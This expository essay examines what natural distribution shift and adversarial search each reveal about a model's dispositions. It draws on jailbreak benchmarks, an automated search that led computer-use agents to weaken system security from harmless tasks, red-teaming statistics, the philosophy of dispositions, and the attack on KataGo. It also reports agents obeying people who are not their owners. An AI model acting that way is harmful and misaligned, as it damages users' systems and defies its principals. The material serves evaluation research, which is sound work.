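# Failures under natural distribution shift and failures found by adversarial search: what each shows about a model's dispositions

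## Two ways of finding a model's failures

Large language models sometimes do things that their developers trained them not to do. Developers and researchers find these failures in two main ways. One is through natural distribution shift, a change in the model's inputs that arises from ordinary use, without anyone choosing inputs to make it fail. For example, the model's behaviour may change when a person writes in a language that was scarce in the training data or keeps a single conversation going for days. The other is through adversarial search, any process, human or automated, that selects inputs because they make the model fail.

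Natural distribution shift and adversarial search can lead to the same behaviour. Computer-use agents are language models that complete tasks by clicking and typing on a computer. Scattered reports from 2024 and 2025 describe these agents damaging users' systems after harmless requests. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered this evidence largely anecdotal, so they built an automated search for such failures. It took harmless tasks from an existing test suite, used a language model to reword each one slightly, ran the agent, examined what the agent had done, and reworded the task again. In one case, an agent asked to set up a restricted account turned on password login for the whole system. Starting from 361 reworded tasks, the search elicited harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku on up to 72.5% of those that concerned the operating system.

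That percentage is the share of starting points from which the search eventually reached a harm, and an ordinary user's chance of encountering one could be far smaller. The online reports come from real use, but nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each report.

### What safety training covers

Developers train a chat assistant in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing, after which it will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Further training on example conversations and on ratings of the model's answers makes it respond like a helpful assistant. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse, and the attack success rate is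 the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

Refusing a plain harmful request and withstanding a disguised one are different abilities. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, written for an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to eight models whose weights anyone can download, first in plain form and then rewritten with eleven known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the rewritten ones. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points among the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they reacted to the look of a jailbreak or failed to understand it. Maple and colleagues treat baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as related but separate properties. They developed no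 new attacks, so the 18.65% figure does not show how often a determined attacker could succeed.

Safety training cannot cover every input. A message of twenty tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), each from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^94 forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the examples in any training set. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues train models to search the space of possible prompts, which they describe as exponentially large, for inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. The way people use models also changes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasons among the reasons last month's conversations may not resemble next month's.

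On an input unlike those in training, the model's behaviour depends on how the training generalises. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025), drawing on Wei and colleagues (2023), gives two reasons why it can generalise badly. The refusals may not extend to a kind of input that the model otherwise handles well, or the training to be helpful may conflict with the training to refuse. Both problems can cause failures without an attacker, and an attacker can also exploit them.

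### The average and the maximum

An assistant chooses its words partly at random, so one input can draw a refusal on the first try and compliance on the fifth. A single answer is therefore a poor description of what the model does with that input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a finer measure, the elicitation probability: the chance that one fixed input produces the behaviour in question when the model's answer is sampled. Write it as

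$$p(x) = \Pr[\,B(o) = 1\,], \quad o \sim M(x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $M(x)$ is the spread of answers the model gives to it, and $B(o)$ equals 1 when the answer $o$ shows the behaviour. In practice a tester samples many answers to the same input and counts. Many inputs in their experiments had small but non-zero values, under 1%, and this held even for jailbreaks that at first appeared not to work.

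Evidence from natural shift estimates an average of $p(x)$. Let $D(x)$ be the share of input $x$ in some mix of innocent inputs. The rate of failure over that mix is

$$\bar{p} = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

and a tester estimates it by drawing inputs from the mix and counting failures. The mix that matters most is the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs a model receives in real use. The formula also makes clear what a natural shift is. When more people start writing in a rare language, $p(x)$ stays as it was for every input, because nobody has altered the model. Only the weights $D(x)$ move, and the average moves with them.

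Adversarial search is after something else, the largest value of $p(x)$ anywhere in a set $X$ of allowed inputs:

$$p_{\max} = \max_{x \in X} p(x)$$

No search can try every input in $X$, so a search yields one input $x^*$ with a high $p(x^*)$. This value is a lower bound on $p_{\max}$, and a better search may raise it. A search that finds nothing does not give an upper bound on $p_{\max}$, because a tester with more time or a better method may still find a failure.

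If a tester tries thousands of inputs a few times each and picks the one that failed most often, its true $p(x)$ is probably lower than the observed rate, because luck helped it get picked. Rerunning the chosen input many times corrects for this. The result also depends on $X$. If $X$ includes an instruction to repeat a given sentence, nearly any competent model will print that sentence, and we learn nothing from a maximum close to 1. What a search shows therefore depends largely on its rules. The harms found in the computer-use study are interesting only because the rewordings had to stay realistic and harmless in intent.

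The number of failures found during a search also doesn't measure the model's average failure rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that open-ended red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, changes the test distribution as new attacks are discovered. By the thousandth attempt, the inputs reflect the previous 999 results and don't represent any fixed mix that a user population would produce.

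### A million inputs

Suppose a model can receive only a million different inputs, all equally likely. Ten of them produce the unwanted behaviour 90% of the time and the others never do. The average rate of the behaviour is 10 × 0.9 / 1,000,000, or 9 in a million.

A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random and runs each once will see at least one failure with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.000009)^{1000} \approx 0.9\%$$

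so about 99 such testers in 100 would report a clean result. An even chance of seeing a failure takes about 77,000 draws, and a 95% chance about 333,000. Meanwhile a service that answered ten million messages a day from this mix would fail about 90 times daily. The numbers are not far from those in real testing. OpenAI estimates failure rates by replaying past conversations with a new model, and it does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It adds that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a run of a million, and gives this as a reason to keep adversarial testing.

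A search can do much better than random drawing if the model responds differently to inputs close to one of the ten bad ones, for example by refusing more hesitantly. The tester can then keep the promising inputs, vary them, and move towards high $p(x)$. After a few hundred well-chosen attempts, the tester may have an input on which the model fails nine times in ten. Without any such sign, the tester has to try inputs one by one and needs about 100,000 tries on average to find the first failure.

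It helps to set two other imaginary models beside this one.

| Model | Average | Maximum | Chance of a failure among 1,000 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten inputs fail 90% of the time | 9 in a million | 90% | 0.9% |
| B: 100,000 inputs fail 90% of the time | 9% | 90% | almost certain |
| C: every input fails 9 times in a million | 9 in a million | 9 in a million | 0.9% |

Random sampling cannot distinguish A from C, and a successful search cannot distinguish A from B, because in both it finds one input that fails 90% of the time. Yet B misbehaves constantly, while almost nobody will ever see A misbehave by accident. C has no weak spot to find, but someone who sent it a million requests would almost certainly get at least one failure. Anthropic's plain-language account of the forecasting work by Jones, Tong and colleagues makes the same point with the example of a jailbreak technique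 that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in use.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result or a failure should change our beliefs about a model. The example is a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in 2,000. A clean result is 0.77 times as probable from the worse model as from the better, so it is very weak evidence. One observed failure is 1.54 times as probable from the worse model. At higher failure rates, such as 1 in 100, the clean result is the stronger evidence.

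Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security vendor, applies the same reasoning to attacks. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a success is nine times as likely from an unsafe model, so the tester learns a good deal from it. If the attack still succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models but 85% of the time against safe ones, a success is only about 1.06 times as likely from an unsafe model. These rates are illustrative, but in general an attack success rate means little unless the tester knows how often the same attack succeeds against a model that is safe in the relevant respect. That comparison is often missing for language models, partly because researchers disagree about which model should serve as the safe one.

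### Cases in between

The phrase "natural distribution shift" comes from research on image recognition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses it for differences that arise from natural variation in datasets, in contrast with synthetic changes such as added noise or adversarial examples. With language models the line is harder to draw, because an attack can be an ordinary sentence. It helps to ask who chose the input, what they chose it for, and how likely it is in use. A puzzled user who writes in a rare language is trying to get help, and such inputs make up a small but real share of traffic. A tester who runs an automated search that ends in a string of nonsense is trying to cause a failure, and that string would practically never appear in use. In many other cases, some of the answers suggest natural shift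 and others suggest adversarial search.

OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are one example of a test set that has features of both methods. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as prompts from real use that previously led a model to misbehave. Real people wrote them for their own purposes, but the developer kept them because a model had failed on them, which is how adversarial search selects inputs. A new model's failure rate on such a set is neither its average over real traffic nor its maximum, because the prompts were selected for the failures of earlier models.

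Staged scenarios share features of both methods. For *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the British government's AI Security Institute built eleven environments in which an agent could act against its operators' wishes, then randomly switched twelve features of the situation on and off over more than 600,000 runs and 23 models. The testers wrote these situations to give misbehaviour a chance, but they did not choose the variations based on the results they produced. The paper acknowledges the standing criticism of earlier work in this style that deliberate searches for concerning behaviour leave its prevalence "in the wild" unclear. Anthropic similarly warns that scores in its staged audits of OpenAI's models depend heavily on the contents of a "fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts".

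Human testers can also make a system fail without tricky wording. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks with live agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Some interactions were benign and some adversarial. The paper presents eleven case studies, including agents that obeyed people who were not their owners. Any agent with an email address will receive requests from strangers in ordinary use. But the researchers were looking for failures, and eleven selected cases can't show how often such failures occur.

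Some users of a public assistant try to break it, so real traffic contains jailbreaks, and an average over all traffic mixes failures under natural shift with failures that people found by adversarial search. An input's likelihood can also change over time. A jailbreak that took one tester a month to find makes up almost none of the traffic on the day it is discovered, but may make up a noticeable share a week after somebody posts it online.

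### From failures to dispositions

Most people who collect a model's failures want to learn its disposition, meaning what it tends to do across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not occurred. Philosophers have argued over how to define dispositions precisely. In AI evaluation the nearest term is propensity, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use for a systematic tendency to produce a particular behaviour.

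One question for the evidence on language models is whether a model's average failure rate or adversarial search better reveals its dispositions. The average is relevant because a tendency should show in what usually happens. But Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a single summary rate is sensitive to the mix of situations in the benchmark and can confuse propensity with capability. For example, a model that misunderstands a request in a rare language may produce a harmful answer without any willingness to do harm. Adversarial search can test a model in circumstances that have not occurred and that ordinary use cannot reach. However, if the search may cover any circumstances, almost every model will fail somewhere, and we learn little about a particular model from a failure that every model shares.

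The second question is how to weigh the two kinds of failure together. A developer deciding on a release may have a failure rate from replayed traffic and a set of successful attacks, with no common unit for comparing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the problem of combining evaluations, usage data and incident reports into one model of risk that could support such a decision.

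## What a disposition is: the sturdy object with one weak point

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is a disposition, as are solubility and a bad temper, because each concerns what a thing would or could do, whatever it actually does. Philosophers have tried for about a century to explain in plainer terms what it takes to have a disposition. One of their examples is a block of concrete that survives almost any fall but shatters in one exact kind of fall. A language model that fails only on an input somebody had to search for is in roughly the same position.

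### The simple conditional analysis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among those who accepted the simple conditional analysis. On this analysis, an object is disposed to do M (the manifestation) in circumstances C (the stimulus condition) if and only if it would do M if C came about. A glass that nobody ever strikes can still be disposed to break when struck, because it would break if somebody struck it.

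In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin's example is a dead wire attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so on that analysis it is live, although it is dead. Philosophers call such a device a fink. A fink can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor comes near. The wire then has the disposition although the conditional is false.

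In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis considers how a defender of the simple analysis might resist. The defender could argue that a reverse fink presumably needs a moment to act, and during that moment the conductor is touching a live wire, so some current should flow. If the fink instead acts instantly, the example depends on a strange kind of causation, and our intuitions about such far-fetched cases may not be worth much.

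Masks are harder to dismiss because they are ordinary. A fragile glass packed in thick foam would survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile, since its fragility is the reason for packing it. Mark Johnston raised this kind of case in 1992, as did Alexander Bird in 1998, who called masks "antidotes". A reverse fink removes the disposition, but the foam leaves the glass as it was and only blocks the process by which the blow would break it.

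A mimic is an object that would break if someone hit it, even though it isn't fragile. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when hit. Someone within earshot hates styrofoam so much that he tears the dish apart when he hears the sound. The dish would break if someone hit it, but only because of him.

Sungho Choi and Lars Bo Gundersen defend the simple analysis by accepting the seemingly wrong conclusion that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck. In their view, it is only disposed to break when struck without its packing. This is consistent, but it makes a glass's dispositions depend on its packing, so one of two molecularly identical glasses could be disposed to break when struck while the other is not.

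Lewis thought that dispositions belong to an object's internal make-up, so on his version of the analysis, an object is disposed to do M in C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. For instance, a live wire has free electrons, and if it kept them while a conductor touched it, they would help to cause the current. Requiring the wire to keep B handles the reverse fink, which works by taking B away. Masks are still a problem, since the packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout and doesn't break. Lewis answered by describing the stimulus more carefully, as a blow without packing. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, argues that a reformulated version can handle masks too.

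### The concrete block

Several of these replies specify C in more detail. Perhaps "fragile" means something like "would break in a one-metre fall on Earth, through ordinary air, onto a surface of a stated hardness". That description includes neither foam nor a styrofoam-hater.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that such repairs fail. One of their counterexamples is a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. It withstands heavy forces, but if it lands on one particular corner, at a precise angle and with a precise force, a chain reaction breaks it. The detailed description of fragility could specify exactly those conditions, which needn't be unusual, and no outside device is interfering. The detailed conditional is then true of the block, but the block still isn't fragile. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*,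 also describes Manley and Wasserman's converse case, a crystal glass that breaks in every ordinary fall except one precisely specified kind, which isn't enough to make it sturdy.

Since one conditional is too few and all of them are too many, Manley and Wasserman turn to proportions. In their proposal, an object is disposed to do M in C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way in which C can come about, with everything that bears on the outcome settled. For a glass, the C-cases of falling include a fall of one metre onto tile, a fall of ten centimetres onto carpet, and so on without end. We can write the proportion as

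$$d = \frac{m(\text{C-cases in which the object does M})}{m(\text{all C-cases})}$$

where $m$ is some way of measuring how large a collection of cases is. The glass has a high $d$. The block's $d$ is close to zero, because the fatal fall is a sliver of all the possible falls. Foam packing no longer matters much either, since falls in foam are only some of the falls a glass could undergo.

The proposal also explains how dispositions come in degrees, which the simple analysis cannot do because a conditional is either true or false. On the proportion view, a champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler because it would break in a larger proportion of falls. Whether we call either of them "fragile" depends on a threshold, which can differ between a kitchen and an aircraft factory and need not be above one half. In Manley and Wasserman's example, Fred becomes violent on about a third of evenings,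 which is enough for us to say that he is disposed to become violent in the evening.

### The choice of cases and their weights

The formula depends on $m$, and $m$ can't be a simple count, because there are infinitely many ways to drop a glass and an infinite collection can be the same size as a part of itself. Sometimes there is a natural substitute for counting, such as length. A line has as many points between 1 and 2 metres as between 2 and 100, but the second stretch is longer. For falls and tempers there is no agreed equivalent of length. Manley and Wasserman suggest borrowing a measure from physics or using objective probabilities, but they are doubtful about both.

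Weighting falls by how often they happen in real life would make a block's fragility depend on its surroundings. Suppose a factory machine drops blocks of this kind on their weak corner every morning. Most of their falls then break them, but the blocks are no more fragile than before. Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, holds that the cases should vary as widely as possible in everything outside the object, so that the proportion in which it breaks reflects the object and not its surroundings.

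Vetter also asks what "suitable" means. An ordinary fragile object might break at least 70% of the times someone drops it. If we count every situation, including years in a cupboard, the figure might be under 1%. If the suitable proportion can be anything from nearly none to nearly all, the word rules out little, and we may be tempted to define it as whatever proportion gives the right answer.

Chance also creates a problem for the proposal. If an object has a 99% chance of breaking in every fall, there is no fall in which we can flatly say it *would* break, so on a strict reading the object isn't fragile at all. Manley and Wasserman consider replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter prefers to make the cases so specific that each includes the outcome of the chance event, and then the object breaks in about 99% of them.

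### One reliable trigger

The block surely has some disposition that an ordinary block lacks. If C is a fall onto that corner, at that angle and with that force, the block breaks in every C-case, so on the proportion view it is disposed to break in such falls. The simple analysis gives the same result, and so does Lewis's, because the weak spot is an intrinsic property that would combine with the fall to cause the breaking. The block can have this narrow disposition without having the broad one we call fragility.

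Causal accounts differ, however, on how much the individual block matters. *Natural Kinds and Dispositions* (Rooij and Schulz, 2021) grounds a disposition in a causal relation between the kind of thing an object is and the manifestation. The block is a difficult case for such an account, because concrete blocks in general don't have the defect.

The other worry is that narrow dispositions are too easy to have, since nearly everything breaks under some treatment. In her own theory, Vetter distinguishes being breakable from being fragile. She defines a disposition by its manifestation alone and treats having one as a kind of possibility, so a soluble substance is one that *can* dissolve. A thing is breakable if it can break in even one possible case, so the block is breakable, as are bricks and steel bridges. A thing is fragile if it can break *easily*, which Vetter understands as breaking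 in enough of the relevant cases. One known failure therefore proves that a thing is breakable but leaves open whether it is fragile.

Vetter supports her emphasis on variety with two imaginary people. Ann loses her temper whenever anyone shouts at her, even slightly, and at no other time. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her, politely tell her to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. They might get angry in a similar share of cases, but we would call Betty more irascible because many more kinds of situation set her off. Vetter adds that a warning about Betty is more significant, since Ann's triggers are easier to avoid.

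Some dispositions do seem to include a trigger. A person with hay fever is disposed to sneeze near flowers, which is more specific than being able to sneeze. Vetter replies that the trigger can be part of the manifestation, so that hay fever is the possibility of flowers making the person sneeze. This wording is less natural, but it still lets us specify which fall breaks the block, which is the information that matters.

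### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical chat models each receive 1,000 kinds of request, including one popular kind that makes up 1% of all messages. The narrow model always fails on the popular kind and never fails on the others. The diffuse model fails 1% of the time on every kind. Both fail on 1% of messages, but choosing the test cases differently would distinguish them.

| Cases | Diffuse model | Narrow model |
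|---|---|---|
| Messages as they arrive in use | 1% | 1% |
| One message of each kind | 1% | 0.1% |
| Only messages of the popular kind | 1% | 100% |
| Messages in use, after the popular kind triples its share | 1% | 3% |

If variety is what counts, the diffuse model is ten times as disposed to fail, and it resembles Betty. On the strict reading of Manley and Wasserman's proposal, it isn't disposed to fail at all, because there is no message on which it certainly would. That seems a good reason to adopt Vetter's correction. The narrow model resembles the block. Anyone who knows which kind of message it fails on can make it fail on the first attempt, while someone who tries the kinds in random order needs about 500 attempts on average. The diffuse model fails after about 100 attempts on average, whatever the messages are. A developer could fix the narrow model by blocking a single kind of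 message, but that would barely help with the diffuse one.

The first row, the average in use, depends partly on the users, much as the block's history depends on the factory machine. A developer still needs that number to estimate how much harm a release will do. But it can triple without any change in the model, so it is a poor measure of the model's disposition alone. The argument over whether a jailbreak shows that a model is misaligned also depends partly on which cases one thinks should count.

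In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote about 2,300 situations in which a user must choose between two courses of action and asks for advice, then sampled 20 answers to each from 25 models. Even where human judges split evenly, a model's 20 answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. On social advice, then, the models are closer to the narrow pattern, in which the situation largely determines the answer. The models' descriptions of their own values predicted their advice poorly. The situations tested traits such as empathy and impulsiveness, so this consistency may not carry over to harmful requests, where Jones, Tong and colleagues found many inputs with small but non-zero chances of failure.

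Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to measure a model's tendencies in a way that doesn't depend on the mix of cases. For each test question, they rate the range of a tendency, such as risk aversion, within which a model would answer well. They then estimate where the model falls on that scale. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others. But the method treats a model's tendency as a single position on a smooth scale, so an isolated weak spot would probably look like noise.

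### Jacobson's predisposition

American courts have had to decide what giving in to temptation shows about a person. Someone whom government agents induce to commit a crime can plead entrapment, and the prosecution must then prove that he was already disposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt that the disposition existed before the government first approached him.

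Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, lawfully bought two magazines of nude photographs of boys shortly before Congress banned receiving sexually explicit images of children by post. Two government agencies then wrote to him over 26 months, posing as five organisations and a pen pal. Some of the letters presented the matter as a fight against censorship. He eventually ordered a banned magazine, and officers arrested him. They searched his house and found nothing else to suggest that he collected such material. Juries usually decide whether there was entrapment, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases* notes, but the Supreme Court found it as a matter of law and reversed his conviction by five votes to four.

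Part of the majority's reasoning concerns evidence. The majority accepted that someone who promptly takes up a bare offer shows that he was already disposed to offend, since people without the disposition would seldom accept. After 26 months of persuasion, more of them might accept, so acceptance is weaker evidence of what the person was like beforehand. Kaur makes the same point about attacks that succeed against safe and unsafe models alike. The majority also found that Jacobson's earlier, legal purchase showed only a general inclination towards a range of acts, not all of them criminal.

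The rest is about fairness. The majority agreed that by May 1987 Jacobson had become disposed to break the law. If the only question had been his disposition when he placed the order, he would have lost. He won because the government had not shown that this disposition was independent of its own letters, and officials may not implant a disposition in an innocent person and then prosecute him for acting on it. That rule limits what the state may do to him and has no bearing on whether he would order again. The high standard of proof also protects against wrongful conviction, and someone who only wanted to estimate the risk of another order would have no reason to insist on it.

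Several justices had earlier favoured an objective test. According to Chan Robles' *Entrapment*, an online legal commentary, this test ignores the defendant's predisposition and depends on whether the agents' methods created a substantial risk that the person they tempted would offend.

Only the evidential part of *Jacobson* transfers easily to language models. Jacobson's disposition may have changed between the first letter and the last. A tester who attacks a model usually doesn't change its weights, the numbers fixed in training, and earlier messages affect the model only as part of its input. If an attack works after a month of trying, the same input would have been just as likely to work on the first day.

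## Image classifiers and a Go program: where the two tests first disagreed

Before chat assistants came into wide use, researchers had tried both natural shift and adversarial search on image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. A classifier never refuses anything, and its mistakes are competence failures, bad outputs caused by misunderstanding the input. Because nobody has to ask what a classifier was willing to do, researchers can ask the simpler question of whether a model that does well on one kind of test also does well on the other.

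### New photographs of the same things

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers measured progress in image recognition by accuracy on its test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website in about the same period and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given category. The workers' instructions were close to the original ones. The researchers then ran existing models on the 10,000 new images, ten for each category.

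Every model did worse, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

The slope of 1.11 means that each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with slightly more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the particular photographs in the old set, since later models would then have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones.

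Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were more likely just slightly harder. They made three versions of the test set from the same pool of images, all correctly labelled, which differed in how often workers had picked each image for its category. When workers had picked the images 73% of the time on average, the models' accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. The choice of which correctly labelled photographs to include therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly as much as accuracy varied across all the modern networks in the study.

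To show how such a shift could lower every score and keep the ranking, Recht and colleagues offer a toy model. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If difficulty has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, accuracy over the whole test set is

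$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Raising $\mu$ lowers every classifier's accuracy, but those with higher $s$ stay ahead. They don't claim that this is the true explanation. If something like it holds, one number per classifier, which the old test had already measured, accounts for most of what this natural shift can reveal.

They also tested a network trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset they had rebuilt in the same way, it lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary network with the same starting score would have.

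### Does one kind of robustness carry over?

A single network can't settle that question. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including new photographs, video frames, blur, noise, simulated weather and adversarial examples. They first had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted images, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on the shifted images, but it also lost far more. Their measure, effective robustness, is

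$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are model $f$'s accuracies on the standard and shifted tests, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same standard score would have. A positive $\rho$ means that the model copes with the shift better than its general ability predicts.

For models without special training, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new photographs almost perfectly. Among the remaining models, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions such as blur and noise correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the new photographs. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was practically zero (−0.05). Methods that made classifiers much harder to attack gave almost no protection against an ordinary change of photographs.

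Video frames were a partial exception. The test took a short run of nearly identical frames and scored each classifier on the one it handled worst. Networks trained against attacks beat the scores predicted from their standard accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. That makes some sense, because choosing the worst of about twenty similar frames is a small search, although every frame is real. But the training had lowered their general accuracy so much that these networks were usually no better on the hard frames than versions trained without attacks, and on the first dataset they were clearly worse.

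Among the models available in 2020, larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, though not reliably. One network trained on 300 times as many images as usual had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on the new ImageNet photographs. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on those photographs from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Another of their test sets, ImageNet-A, consists of unaltered photographs that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Scores also rose quickly on Swag, a language test whose makers had filtered the questions to defeat existing models. The best model scored 59% at publication, and a new one reached 86% two months later. Questions chosen because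 one generation of models fails them may be weak evidence about the next, which is a reason for caution with sets like OpenAI's Challenging Prompts.

### Two explanations of adversarial examples

Whether an adversarial example shows anything about a classifier's dispositions depends on why the example exists. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that people don't notice and that predict the right label, but that a tiny change can destroy or reverse. If photographs of cats tend to have a certain faint texture, for example, a classifier that uses the texture will do well on ordinary photographs of cats, but an attacker can add the texture to a photograph of a dog so that the classifier labels it a cat.

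On this account, the classifier was already using the texture on ordinary photographs, where the texture led to correct answers, and the attack only exposed this. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that this would also explain why an image built to fool one network often fools another, since both have learned the same useful pattern from the world.

The other explanation needs no hidden patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, traces adversarial examples to the ordinary rate at which classifiers misread images with random noise added. The link is geometric. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of about 150,000 numbers. If we add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number, the noisy copy typically lies about $388\sigma$ from the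 original, since 388 is the square root of 150,000 or so. Now suppose that the classifier misreads 1% of the noisy copies, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat. The distance from the original to the nearest error is then

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx 2.33\sigma$$

If a classifier misreads 1% of the noisy copies of an image and the boundary of its errors is flat, the nearest error is $2.33\sigma$ from the image, about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise is spread over 150,000 directions and moves the image only slightly in the one that leads to an error, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into that direction. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would move the nearest error only to $4.75\sigma$. A curved boundary changes little, because a theorem about normal distributions shows that when the error rate is 1%, at least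 half of the noisy copies lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region.

If this explanation is complete, an adversarial example shows only that the classifier's error rate in noise isn't zero, which random sampling would have shown already. Any classifier with the same error rate would have errors about as close to the image, so finding one doesn't distinguish this classifier from the others. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy images had many such errors around most of the test images.

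The two accounts are compatible, since some adversarial examples may exploit a useful pattern while others are plain mistakes that lie close to the original input. Preetum Nakkiran took roughly that position in a 2019 reply called *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, that networks pack more features into their internal representations than those representations have dimensions.

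### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, the search found a failure that is much easier to understand. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it looks ahead through possible continuations, an effort measured in visits. Above about 128 visits per move, it is stronger than any human.

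Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting it to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules. After they added a simple rule to stop KataGo from passing too soon, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

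So they ran the search again on the patched program and found a different weakness. The new attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of its own stones, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

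The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. More look-ahead lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home computers. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, went back to its last chance to win in each, and let it search that position with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

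Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker's strength is specific to KataGo and similar programs. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server.

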